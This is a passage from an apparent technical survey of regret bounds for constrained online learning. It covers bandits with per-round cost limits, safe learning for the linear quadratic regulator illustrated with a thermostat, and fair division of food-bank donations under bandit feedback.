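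### A limit on what each patient experiences

Chen and colleagues' second argument, that a limit on averages is already a soft limit, also supports the opposite conclusion, that the limit should apply to actual results. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) requires the actual cost in each round to stay below τ with probability at least 1 − δ.

In their model, the learner chooses a dose between 0 and 1, and a known function converts the dose into a strength g between 0 and 1. Both the patient's average reaction and its random variation are proportional to g. A dose meets the requirement if

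g × (average cost at full strength + κ·√(2·log(1/δ))) ≤ τ,

where κ measures the size of the random variation. Suppose the average toxicity at full strength is 0.5, the limit is also 0.5 and κ is 0.2. A limit on the average permits the full dose, although about half the patients would then exceed 0.5 if the variation is symmetric. If at most 1% may exceed it, the bracket is about 1.11 and the strength can be no more than 45%.

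Their algorithm's regret is of order d√T up to logarithms, times a factor that grows as 1/τ. It needs no exploration phase. A strict limit does not reduce the information from each trial, because dividing an observed result by g gives the patient's reaction at full strength plus noise of a constant size, whatever the dose. This assumes that the noise shrinks in proportion to the dose. A patient's blood pressure also varies for reasons unrelated to the drug, and with noise of that kind small doses would again be less informative.

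A stricter requirement can lower the learner's reward even though the regret bound does not depend on δ. Dragazis and Pacchiano measure regret against the best policy that meets the same requirement, and that policy also has to use the lower dose. So in the example above, the loss from giving 45% instead of the full strength does not count as regret.

In Dragazis and Pacchiano's experiments with ten limits between 0.1 and 1, their algorithm's actual cost exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds, compared with 13% to 24% for a method that controlled only the expected cost. They also ran their algorithm on NASA data about ageing batteries, with the current as the dose, the change in voltage as the reward and the temperature as the cost. They fitted a linear model to about half the data and then treated it as the truth, so this test shows that the algorithm can handle more than 2,000 features but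 gives little evidence about whether a real battery would stay below its temperature limit.

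## 2019 to 2025: Control problems in which the safety limit speeds up learning

A hard safety limit usually slows learning because it makes each trial smaller. But in one well-studied control problem, obeying the limit also gives the learner information that it would otherwise need extra exploration to get. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2024) calls this "free exploration".

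One of their applications is keeping a room near a target temperature. Let x be the room's current deviation from the target in degrees, and let u be the amount of heating, with negative values for cooling. The deviation in the next round is

x′ = ax + bu + w.

Here a is the fraction of a deviation that remains if the thermostat does nothing, b is the number of degrees that one unit of heating adds, and w is random noise from the weather and open doors. The learner starts without the values of a and b. Each round adds a penalty of qx² + ru², which is small when the temperature stays near the target and the thermostat uses little energy. Control theorists call this problem the linear quadratic regulator. Regret is now the extra penalty compared with a good controller that is given a and b. The safety limit requires the expected next deviation, ax + bu, to stay within a fixed band around the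 target.

### Why a linear controller cannot tell a from b

Without a limit, the best controller is linear. It sets u = −Kx, so with K = 0.8 it applies 0.8 units of cooling for every degree of excess heat. The room then follows

x′ = (a − bK)x + w,

and the data show only the single number a − bK. A room with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 behaves exactly like one with a = 1 and b = 0.625, because both leave half of each deviation for the next round. All the pairs (x, u) lie on one line, so more data can't separate a from b, just as showing one web page ten thousand times told the company nothing about its second feature.

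The learner needs to know both a and b, because the best K and the cooling that keeps a hot room within the limit depend on both. Changing K would reveal a second combination of a and b, but the changes shrink as the learner settles on one controller. Learners without a limit therefore often add random heating to their controls. By the square law for small trials, random heating of size h leaves an error of about 1/(h√t) after t rounds.

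### Errors cost more near a limit

The same error does more damage when the best permitted policy lies on a limit. Suppose a setting z has a loss of (z − 1)². Without a limit, the best setting is 1, and missing it by 0.03 adds only 0.0009 to the loss. If z may not exceed 0.5, the best permitted setting has a loss of 0.25, and staying 0.03 below the limit raises the loss to 0.281, an increase of 0.031. The loss curve is flat at its lowest point but slopes at the limit, so the increase there is roughly proportional to the error instead of its square.

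This difference changes how fast regret grows. Suppose a learner explores for 1,000 of a million rounds, which leaves an error of about 0.03. Ignoring constants, without a limit it then loses 0.001 per round, for a total of 1,000, or √T. Near a limit it loses 0.03 per round, for a total of about 32,000. Exploring for longer, as Safe-LUCB does, lowers that total to about 10,000, or T^(2/3).

Dean, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, showed how to add random controls without breaking a limit. Their method treats the added noise as part of the disturbance and looks for a controller that stays within the limits under every possible disturbance and every plausible system. This works only if the disturbances are bounded. In a simulation, the largest random control they could add fell as the limits became tighter. Their bound on how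 much worse the final controller performs than the best one is proportional to the estimation error, plus a term that disappears for small errors only if the best controller stays clear of the limits. In the same simulation, the main difficulty was finding a safe controller at all. The method found none when the estimation error was 0.05 or more, but its controller was nearly optimal when the error was 0.03 or less.

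Li, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees*, developed an algorithm that improves its controller while the system runs, and proved regret of order T^(2/3). (Schiffer and Janson credit both papers with this rate, although Dean and colleagues only bound the cost of the controller they design after collecting data.) The algorithm works in episodes, each twice as long as the one before. It adds random controls at the start of each episode, re-estimates the system, and adds none for the rest. It also moves from one controller to the next in small steps, because switching abruptly between two safe controllers could still break a limit. A drone's position, for example, would reflect the old controller while its movements followed the new one.

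The learner needs a phase without random controls because adding noise of size h forces it to stay about h further inside the limit, which increases its loss. If it added noise in every round, it would lose about h + 1/(h√T) per round over T rounds. The best h is T^(−1/4), which gives a total loss of about T^(3/4), or about 32,000 over a million rounds.

### What the learner finds out at the limit

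A truncated linear controller sets u = −Kx as long as this keeps the expected next deviation inside the band. Otherwise it applies just enough heating or cooling to bring the expected deviation to the edge of the band. If the upper edge is D, the control for a room that is too warm is then

u = (D − ax)/b.

Suppose the band runs from −1 to 1 degrees, a is 0.9, b is 0.5 and K is 0.8. The linear rule halves each deviation, so it keeps the expected deviation within the band as long as the room is within 2 degrees of the target. When the room is 3 degrees too warm, the linear rule applies 2.4 units of cooling and leaves an expected deviation of 1.5 degrees. The truncated controller applies 3.4 units and leaves an expected deviation of 1 degree, the edge of the band.

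A learner that doesn't know a and b can't calculate the 3.4. Suppose it has learned that a − 0.8b = 0.5 but still considers all three rooms in the following table possible. The room with the weakest cooling would need 3.73 units, so the learner must apply that much to be safe in all three. The table gives the expected next deviation in each room.

| Possible room | 1 degree too warm, cooling 0.8 | 3 degrees too warm, cooling 2.4 | 3 degrees too warm, cooling 3.73 |
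|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.8, b = 0.375 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| a = 0.9, b = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| a = 1.0, b = 0.625 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 |

Under the linear rule, the learner could never tell these rooms apart, however much data it collected. With the extra cooling, their predicted temperatures differ by 0.17 degrees. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree, averaging about 140 such rounds reduces the standard error to half that difference.

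Rearranging the equation for the room shows how much the learner gains:

x′ = (a − bK)x + b(u + Kx) + w.

The learner gets separate information about b only when u + Kx is not zero. With random heating, this term equals h. At the safety limit, it equals the extra cooling, which doesn't shrink as the learner's estimates improve. In this example with normally distributed noise, the truncated controller departs from the linear rule in about 8% of rounds, by a rough calculation. Together, these departures provide as much information as random heating of 0.14 units in every round. The error in the estimate of b after t rounds is then about 7/√t, or 0.007 after a million rounds.

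Random heating of that size would add about 30,000 to the cost over a million rounds if q and r are both 1. The extra cooling at the limit uses energy too, but a truncated controller that knew a and b would also apply it, so it doesn't count as regret. Guaranteed shares also produced data without adding regret, because the best policy had to make the forced plays too.

With an error of about 1/√t in round t, the learner can tolerate a loss proportional to the error. These losses add up to about 2√T, or 2,000 over a million rounds. The limit increases the loss from a given error but also makes estimates more accurate. The two effects roughly cancel, so regret is of order √T, as it is without a limit.

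### Either the limit binds often or it hardly matters

The argument works only if the room reaches the limit often enough. Schiffer and Janson (2024) ensure this by assuming that the noise has some fixed probability of moving the room's temperature from the lower edge of the band to the point where truncation begins on the other side. In the example, that is a jump from −1 to 2 degrees, which normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 produces about once in 740 rounds. Under this assumption, they prove regret of order √T. For all other sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, they prove a weaker bound, of order T^(2/3).

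In *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, the second of two papers with this main title, Schiffer and Janson (2025) proved a √T regret bound for all sub-Gaussian noise. Their algorithm first determines how much the safety limit matters.

1. For about √T rounds, it follows a controller known to be safe and adds a little random heating. This reduces the error in a and b to about T^(−1/4).
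2. It calculates the best controller without a limit, and the deviation at which that controller would first break the limit. It compares this with the largest deviation the noise can produce in a room that respects the limit.
3. If the second number exceeds the first by no more than about T^(−1/4), it keeps the unconstrained controller and corrects it in the few rounds where it might break the limit.
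4. Otherwise, it repeatedly re-estimates a and b and uses the best truncated controller for the estimate, adjusted to be safe for every plausible a and b.

Suppose that the best unconstrained controller has K = 0.8, which first breaks the limit at 2 degrees, and that the noise never exceeds 1.03 degrees. The room starts each round with an expected deviation of at most 1, so it never gets more than 2.03 degrees too warm. Over a million rounds, T^(−1/4) is about 0.03, so step 3 applies. The room is more than 2 degrees too warm in at most about 3% of rounds, and each correction adds about 0.03 to the loss. The corrections therefore add about 0.001 per round, or 1,000 in total, which is again √T. The learner learns almost nothing at the limit, but it doesn't need to, because the problem is nearly unconstrained and an error adds only its square to the loss.

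In step 4, the room reaches the limit in a constant fraction of rounds. Whenever the room is below the point of truncation, the noise has a fixed chance of raising it by a fixed amount, so it can't stay away from the limit for long. As a further safeguard, the algorithm picks the plausible values of a and b for which the best controller corrects deviations most slowly, so that a cautious estimate doesn't keep the room away from the limit.

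No algorithm can improve on √T in general, because a problem with very loose limits is an ordinary control problem, for which researchers have proved a lower bound of that order. But the theorem's bound leaves out constants that can be very large when the limit binds rarely. If the band in the example were twice as wide, the limit would provide less than a two-hundredth as much information per round, and the algorithm would still rely on that information because normally distributed noise has no maximum. The proof also requires the error in a and b to be below 1/(log T)^46. An error of T^(−1/4) meets this condition only when T exceeds roughly 10^574. The theorem therefore establishes how regret grows in the long run but gives no guarantee for a thermostat that runs for a million rounds.

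### A stronger comparison, and what it assumes

Schiffer and Janson also measure regret against a more demanding standard, the best truncated controller, whereas Li and colleagues and Dean and colleagues use the best linear controller that is always safe. If the limit applies to the expected next state and the noise is unbounded, the only linear controller that is always safe is K = a/b, which is set to remove every deviation in a single round. With a = 0.9, b = 0.5 and q = r = 1, its cost is about 4.2 per round, compared with about 2.3 for the truncated controller with K = 0.8. Truncated controllers can also respond differently to deviations above and below the target, which is useful when, for example, a greenhouse tolerates heat better than frost.

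The result assumes that the learner knows the noise distribution and a range that contains a and b, and that it starts with a controller that keeps the expected state slightly inside the safety limit, even after unusually large noise. The safety limit applies only to the expected next state, but if the noise is bounded, a designer can also protect the actual temperature by narrowing the band by the largest possible noise. The result also assumes no limit on heating or cooling, although a real air conditioner might not manage the 3.73 units in the example. Schiffer and Janson expect a modified algorithm could respect limits on heating and cooling, but leave the proof to later work.

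The restriction to one dimension is harder to remove. A thermostat can always bring the expected temperature back into the band in one round, whereas a drone flying too fast towards a wall may need several rounds to stop. Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, reached √T regret in any number of dimensions with a different approach. They assume normally distributed noise and require each limit to hold with probability at least 1 − δ in each round. For a system that has settled around zero, this amounts to a limit on its variance. For example, if a room may be more than 2 degrees too warm in at most 5% of rounds, the standard deviation of its temperature must be no more than about 1.2 degrees.

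Like ROFUL, the algorithm by Hutchinson and colleagues chooses an optimistic policy and scales it back until it is certainly safe, here by mixing it with the policy of doing nothing. It reaches √T regret without truncation, though they measure regret only against linear controllers and assume that doing nothing is stable and strictly within the limits. For limits that must hold under every possible disturbance, they cite T^(2/3) as the best rate in several dimensions.

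### Exploration that is free from the start

A learner in an ordinary bandit problem may have a test period in which mistakes don't count, such as a beta release or a robot's calibration in a laboratory. Hou, Zhong and Tan (2026), in *On the Benefits of Free Exploration for Regret Minimization in Multi-Armed Bandits*, study how much such a period reduces regret. If two pages have click rates of 0.6 and 0.5, an algorithm that performs well on all such problems must show the worse page about 680 times in a million rounds, losing about 68 clicks. Trials in the test period reduce regret only by replacing these displays, so the period has to include many displays of the worse page even after the learner has identified it.

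The reduction in regret changes abruptly with the length of the test period. Suppose half the arms are equally good and the other half equally bad. At first the learner divides its free trials evenly, so only half of them reduce regret. Once it can recognise the bad arms, it uses all further free trials on them, and in the theoretical bound regret falls twice as fast until almost none is left. If the test period grows faster than log T, the remaining regret no longer grows with T. A test period can therefore reduce regret below the minimum for an ordinary bandit learner, whereas the free information at a safety limit only brings regret back to the √T rate of a thermostat without a limit.

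## 2024 to 2025: Dividing goods fairly before knowing what people value

A food bank that supplies several food pantries can always give each pantry the same chance of receiving every item. This is fair whatever the pantries need, and it gives the food bank data about every pantry and every kind of food. In *Honor Among Bandits*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2024) study how quickly a learner that starts this way can find a better division while treating everyone fairly in every round.

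The model has n recipients and m types of item. One item arrives in each round, and the food bank must give it to somebody at once because the food may spoil. Recipient i's value for an item of type k is a fixed average μᵢₖ plus noise. The food bank doesn't know these averages, and only the recipient who gets an item can report what it was worth. A real example is Food Drop, a programme in Indiana that sends truckloads of rejected food to food banks instead of landfills. Its organisers can't predict what the next truck will carry.

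Each pair of a recipient and an item type is an arm. Before an item arrives, the learner chooses an allocation, a table in which Xᵢₖ is the probability that recipient i gets the item if it is of type k. The learner tries to maximise welfare, the sum of all recipients' expected values, under one of two floors. Proportionality requires for every recipient i that

Σₖ Xᵢₖμᵢₖ ≥ (1/n)·Σₖ μᵢₖ,

so that everyone expects at least 1/n of what they would get if they received everything. Envy-freeness requires for every other recipient j that

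Σₖ Xᵢₖμᵢₖ ≥ Σₖ Xⱼₖμᵢₖ,

so that nobody would rather have another's chances. The chosen floor must hold in every round, with probability at least 1 − 1/T over the whole run. An envy-free allocation is always proportional, and for two recipients the two rules are equivalent.

Neither rule matches the fairness rules for arms. A proportional division may have to give an item more often to someone who values it less, which the rule against favouring worse arms forbids. It may also never give a pantry a certain type of food, which a rule guaranteeing each arm a share would forbid.

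### Fair whatever people value

If every recipient gets each item with probability 1/n, they all have the same chances and each expects 1/n of their total value. Equal random allocation therefore meets both floors whatever the recipients' values are, so the learner can use it as its conservative action from the first round. It also samples every pair of recipient and item type. With five pantries and four types of food, each pair gets about 500 observations in 10,000 rounds.

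Under a per-round floor on reward, the learner could make only small changes to the baseline, and the baseline needed slack, meaning it had to earn more than the floor. Equal allocation has no slack under the proportionality rule, but it doesn't need any, because it is already a full-size experiment on every pairing of a person and a good.

The drawback of equal allocation is low welfare. Suppose pantry 1 values bread at 0.9 and fruit at 0.1, while pantry 2 values them at 0.6 and 0.4. Without a fairness rule, the best division gives all the bread to pantry 1 and all the fruit to pantry 2. With one item of each type, welfare is then 1.3, but pantry 2 gets only 0.4 of its total value of 1. To reach 0.5, it needs a sixth of the bread, which lowers welfare to 1.25. Equal allocation lowers it further, to 1.0.

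A learner that doesn't know the values exactly has to give pantry 2 more. If each of pantry 2's values may be 0.05 lower than estimated, the bread may be worth only 0.55 and the fruit 0.35. Pantry 2 then needs 0.15/0.55, or about 0.273, of the bread to guarantee a value of 0.5.

| Allocation | Pantry 2's share of the bread | Value to pantry 1 | Value to pantry 2 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best without a rule | 0 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 1.300 |
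| Best proportional | 0.167 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 1.250 |
| Certainly fair, values known to ±0.025 | 0.217 | 0.704 | 0.530 | 1.235 |
| Certainly fair, values known to ±0.05 | 0.273 | 0.655 | 0.564 | 1.218 |
| Equal, including half of the fruit each | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

Welfare is about 0.032 lower than under the best proportional division when the uncertainty is 0.05, and about 0.015 lower when it is 0.025. The loss is roughly proportional to the uncertainty, as it was for a thermostat near its limit.

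### Creating slack with a common pot

An allocation is certain to be fair only if it leaves some slack for errors in the estimates. Procaccia and colleagues prove that for both fairness rules, a small slack γ lowers welfare by at most a constant times γ. This bound does not hold for linear limits in general. Under other kinds of limit, slack might be impossible or might greatly lower welfare.

For proportionality, the proof uses a common pot. In the example, pantry 1 is 0.25 above its floor and pantry 2 is exactly at its floor. Suppose pantry 1 puts a tenth of the bread into the pot and the two pantries divide it equally. Pantry 2 gains a twentieth of the bread, worth 0.03 to it, and pantry 1 stays well above its floor. Both now have slack, and welfare has fallen by only 0.015.

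The recipients' combined slack may be too small for the exploration the learner needs. But that slack exactly equals the difference in welfare between the best fair division and equal allocation (0.25 in the example). If it is small, the learner loses little by using equal allocation, which is fair whatever the recipients value and needs no slack.

The theorems assume that every average value is at least some known a > 0. Without this assumption, learning can be impossible. Suppose pantry 1 can use only one of two foods, and even that food is useful in only one of every T² deliveries. Over T rounds, the food bank will probably never see a useful delivery, so it cannot find out which food pantry 1 needs. Equal allocation is the only division that is fair whichever food pantry 1 needs. If pantry 1 needs the second food and pantry 2 values the foods at 1 and 0.5, equal allocation loses about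 0.5 in every round.

Envy-freeness makes slack harder to create. Giving everyone an equal share of the pot adds the same goods to both sides of each comparison, so it doesn't reduce anyone's envy. Two recipients with identical values can't both strictly prefer their own allocations, so the proof allows them identical allocations instead of requiring slack between them. The proof uses a graph of who is close to envying whom and changes the allocation step by step. Some steps take goods from recipients whom others nearly envy. In other steps, everyone in a cycle exchanges half of their allocation for half of the next recipient's, or everyone in a group receives the same average allocation.

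The process ends after at most n³ steps, but the slack can shrink at each step, so the constant in the proof is exponential in n. For three recipients and values that differ by at most a factor of 40, this constant is about 10^58, and the slack guarantee applies only when T exceeds roughly 10^174. Procaccia and colleagues expect the true dependence to be much milder. For proportionality, their constants are polynomial in n.

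### Explore, then commit

Their algorithm has four steps.

1. For T^(2/3) rounds, use equal random allocation.
2. Estimate every average value and put a confidence interval around it.
3. Find the allocation with the highest estimated welfare among those that are fair under all plausible values.
4. Use this allocation in all remaining rounds.

Because slack causes little loss, the loss per round after the first step is proportional to the error in the estimates. The regret is therefore of order T^(2/3), as it was for Safe-LUCB with a safety gap of zero. But here the trials are always full-size, so the regret has no extra factor for small steps.

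In step 3, the learner has to check infinitely many combinations of values, but it can do this in polynomial time because finding a combination that breaks a floor is easy.

At realistic horizons, the proved intervals are very wide. In the bread-and-fruit example with a million rounds, the formula gives an uncertainty of about 0.23 for each value after step 1. Even if the estimates are exactly right, only equal allocation is certain to be fair, and the learner commits to it permanently. A better division becomes possible once the uncertainty is below 0.15, which requires a horizon of about five million rounds.

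Procaccia and colleagues also show that no algorithm can improve on T^(2/3) by more than a logarithmic factor in their model. Suppose pantry 1 values bread at 2 and fruit at 3, while pantry 2 values bread at 1 and fruit at either 1 or 1 + T^(−1/3). If pantry 2 values fruit at 1, the best fair division gives it all of the bread and none of the fruit. If it values fruit at 1 + T^(−1/3), which is 1.01 for a million rounds, the bread is worth slightly less than half of pantry 2's total, so pantry 2 must also get about half a per cent of the fruit.

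To tell the two cases apart, the learner has to send fruit to pantry 2 about T^(2/3) times, and in the first case each of these deliveries lowers welfare. Always giving pantry 2 enough fruit to be safe loses about T^(−1/3) per round, or about T^(2/3) over T rounds. The problem is hard because pantry 2's floor depends on its value for a food it never receives under the best division.

### What a known total adds

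Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Online Fair Division with Bandit Learning*, also assume that each recipient's average values add up to 1. Fair division researchers often make this assumption because it gives every recipient equal weight in total welfare. It gives the learner useful information without changing which allocations are fair, since both rules compare each recipient's values only with that recipient's other values.

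The proportionality floor becomes simply

Σₖ Xᵢₖμᵢₖ ≥ 1/n.

An error in μᵢₖ now matters only in proportion to Xᵢₖ, the share of that item that the recipient gets. In the hard case above, pantry 2's values would be either 0.5 and 0.5 or about 0.4975 and 0.5025. The learner can tell which from the bread it already delivers to pantry 2, so it no longer has to send any fruit there. The best policy produces information about its limit, as the thermostat's extra cooling did.

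### Why one linear program explores too little

Schiffer and Zhang's algorithm also starts with equal allocation. It then updates its estimates in every round and solves a linear program to find the allocation with the highest optimistic welfare among those that are fair under all plausible values. This is the usual combination of optimism about reward and pessimism about the floor, but by itself it can get stuck.

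Suppose four pantries each need an expected value of 0.25. One gets 0.23 from goods that nobody else wants, so it needs another 0.02. The learner can provide this with cereal, which is worth 0.20 to this pantry, or with soup, which is worth 0.19. Each would be worth 0.50 to another pantry. Cereal is the better choice because a tenth of it would be enough and would lower welfare by 0.030, while providing the same value with soup would lower it by 0.0326.

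Now suppose the learner knows the value of soup exactly but the value of cereal only to within 0.05. To be certain of providing 0.02, it has to give the pantry 0.02/0.15, or 13%, of the cereal. Even under the optimistic assumption that the pantry values cereal at 0.25, welfare falls by 0.0333, slightly more than with soup. The linear program therefore chooses soup. Delivering soup provides no information about the value of cereal, so the learner chooses soup in every round and loses about 2,600 over a million rounds.

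A second round of linear programs prevents this. For each recipient and item type, the algorithm finds the allocation that gives that recipient the largest share of that type. It considers only allocations that are certain to be fair and whose optimistic welfare is close to that of the first solution. It then uses the average of the allocations it found. Because the floors are linear, an average of fair allocations is also fair.

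In the example, the division with cereal is only 0.0007 worse than the division with soup by the optimistic measure, well within the algorithm's tolerance. The pantry therefore gets some cereal in every round, and the learner finds out what cereal is worth to the pantry. The tolerance is proportional to the remaining uncertainty, so this extra exploration shrinks as the estimates improve.

The average gives each pair at least 1/(nm) of the largest share it would get under any allocation within the tolerance. So if uncertainty about a pair could still cause a loss, the learner is also collecting data on that pair. The usual UCB argument then applies again, and total regret is of order √T.

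The equal-allocation phase has to last for about √T rounds because creating slack changes the shares slightly, possibly in favour of pairs that the learner samples less. After √T rounds, the errors and the changes in the shares are both about T^(−1/4). Their product is about 1/√T per round, which adds up to √T over T rounds. As in an ordinary bandit problem, no algorithm can have a better rate in T.

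The linear programs as printed mistakenly also test combinations of values that do not add up to 1. If pantry 2's values for bread and fruit were both 0.05 too high, even equal allocation would give it only 0.45, and the program might have no solution. Testing only values that add up to 1 avoids this problem and lowers pantry 2's certainly fair share of the bread from 0.273 to 0.231 at an uncertainty of 0.05, and from 0.217 to 0.200 at 0.025.

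### Envy depends on what others receive

The same assumption does not help with envy-freeness. Whether one person envies another depends on how much the first values the second's goods, which the first may never get. Schiffer and Zhang prove that, even with known totals, regret under envy-freeness must be of order T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. Their proof uses three people with the following values, in units of 1/42.

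| Person | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 21 | 1 |
| 2 | 19 | 19 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 40 |

The best envy-free division gives item 1 to person 2, item 2 to person 1 and item 3 to person 3. Person 2 values items 1 and 2 equally, so they only just avoid envying person 1. In a second version of the problem, person 2's value for item 2 is higher by T^(−1/3) and their value for item 3 is lower by the same amount. Person 2's values still add up to 1, but under the same division they would now envy person 1.

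The two versions differ only in person 2's values for items 2 and 3, and the best division in the first version gives person 2 neither item. Detecting a difference of T^(−1/3) takes about T^(2/3) observations. In the first version, any envy-free allocation has regret of at least 1/42 of the share of items 2 and 3 that it gives person 2. If the learner gives person 2 too little of these items to tell the versions apart, it violates envy-freeness in the second version with probability at least 1/8.

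The example needs a third person because envy-freeness and proportionality are equivalent for two people. It also needs a third item because, with only two, a known total would let the learner calculate person 2's value for item 2 from their value for item 1.

This shows that the loss grows at different rates under the two rules, but the loss in the example is small over an ordinary number of rounds. Over a million rounds, always giving person 2 about 1% of item 2 would prevent envy in both versions. In the first version, this would lose about 500 out of a total welfare of about 1.9 million.

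### From expected fairness to a real food bank

Both papers are purely theoretical, and a food bank would find it hard to use the √T algorithm. Its regret bound is of order n⁵m³√T. With five pantries and four types of food, n⁵m³ is 200,000, so the bound is useful only after more than 40 billion deliveries. The equal-allocation phase lasts √T·log²T rounds, which is about 191,000 out of a million. It is shorter than the simpler algorithm's T^(2/3) rounds only when T exceeds about 10^20.

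The algorithm's running time is exponential in n and m. It sets the tolerance for the second round of linear programs by finding the best fair allocation for every plausible table of values on a fine grid. For two pantries, two foods and a million rounds, the grid contains about 600 million tables at the end of the equal-allocation phase. Schiffer and Zhang leave open whether a fast algorithm can achieve the same rate, and no later paper appears to present one.

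Procaccia and colleagues cite data from a food-donation programme in which 169 donors made 1,760 donations to 277 organisations over five months. They argue from this that the model can reasonably add up the values of separate deliveries, because each organisation received one only every three or four weeks. But such rare deliveries also provide little information. With ten types of food, there would be 2,770 pairs of organisation and food type to learn about, more than the number of donations.

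*Keep Everyone Happy* (2024) deals with this shortage by predicting values from the features of items and recipients, as a contextual bandit does. One pantry's report on tinned soup then helps to predict how much another would value tinned beans. The method includes fairness in the quantity it maximises. *Learning Fair Division from Bandit Feedback* (Yamada, Komiyama and colleagues, 2024) does the same with Nash social welfare, the geometric mean of the recipients' values. Its learner starts with no information about the values or how often each type of item arrives, and its Nash welfare approaches the best possible in the long run. Giving someone a very small share lowers both objectives, but neither method guarantees anyone a minimum.

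The floors of Procaccia and colleagues apply only to expected values. In each round, one pantry gets the item and the others get nothing. Even a food bank that knows every average can't guarantee an envy-free final division, because it doesn't know what a particular delivery will be worth. With two recipients and one type of item, the probability that somebody's envy exceeds √t after t rounds is at least 1/16. Procaccia and colleagues also show that if an algorithm is envy-free in expectation and values are bounded, envy very probably stays below √T·log T. For a million rounds, the two thresholds are 1,000 and about 14,000.

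They also ask whether requiring fairness only over the whole period would be enough. This would not increase welfare for a food bank that knows the averages, because it could get the same result by using the average of its planned allocations in every round. The argument does not show whether a learner would benefit from being allowed to make up for unfair rounds later.

### Fairness in the actual division

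Three papers from 2026 study the actual division of goods instead of expected values. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Envy-Free Allocation of Indivisible Goods via Noisy Queries*, consider two people and m items whose values lie between 0 and 1. The learner can request noisy reports of both people's values before dividing the items. Assigning each item by coin toss would be envy-free in expectation without any queries, so that guarantee is weak. If some division exists in which each person prefers their own items by at least Δ, finding an actual envy-free division takes about m^2.5/Δ² queries, up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 items and Δ = 2,000, this is 2,500 queries, or one for every four items. A simpler method, which sums the largest possible error for each item, would need about 250,000. The rate holds only when Δ is well above m^(1/4), and Li and colleagues prove that no method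 can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors.

*Learning Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items from Limited Feedback* (Liu, Kempe and Micha, 2026) does not require fairness during learning. Its learner might, for example, propose a weekly timetable for a laboratory shared by several research groups, and receive one complaint if the timetable is unfair. The paper uses envy-freeness up to one item, a rule weaker than full envy-freeness, under which any envy must disappear if the envied group gives up a single item. Giving a disputed item to whoever complained can lead to an endless cycle, so the learner instead keeps a set of possible values consistent with all past complaints, and each new complaint rules out part of this set. If the value of a bundle is the sum of its items' values, this method reaches a fair division after a polynomial number of proposals. If the learner is told only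 that a timetable is unfair, and not who envies whom, the number of proposals can grow exponentially with the number of groups.

*Online Fair Division under an Oblivious Adversary* (2026) returns to items that arrive one by one, in a sequence that an adversary fixes in advance. Its method, Deficit Allocation, favours people who have so far received little relative to their shares. This gives a stronger guarantee of proportionality in the actual division than equal random allocation does, but it loses the guarantee of proportionality in expectation, which equal random allocation provides.
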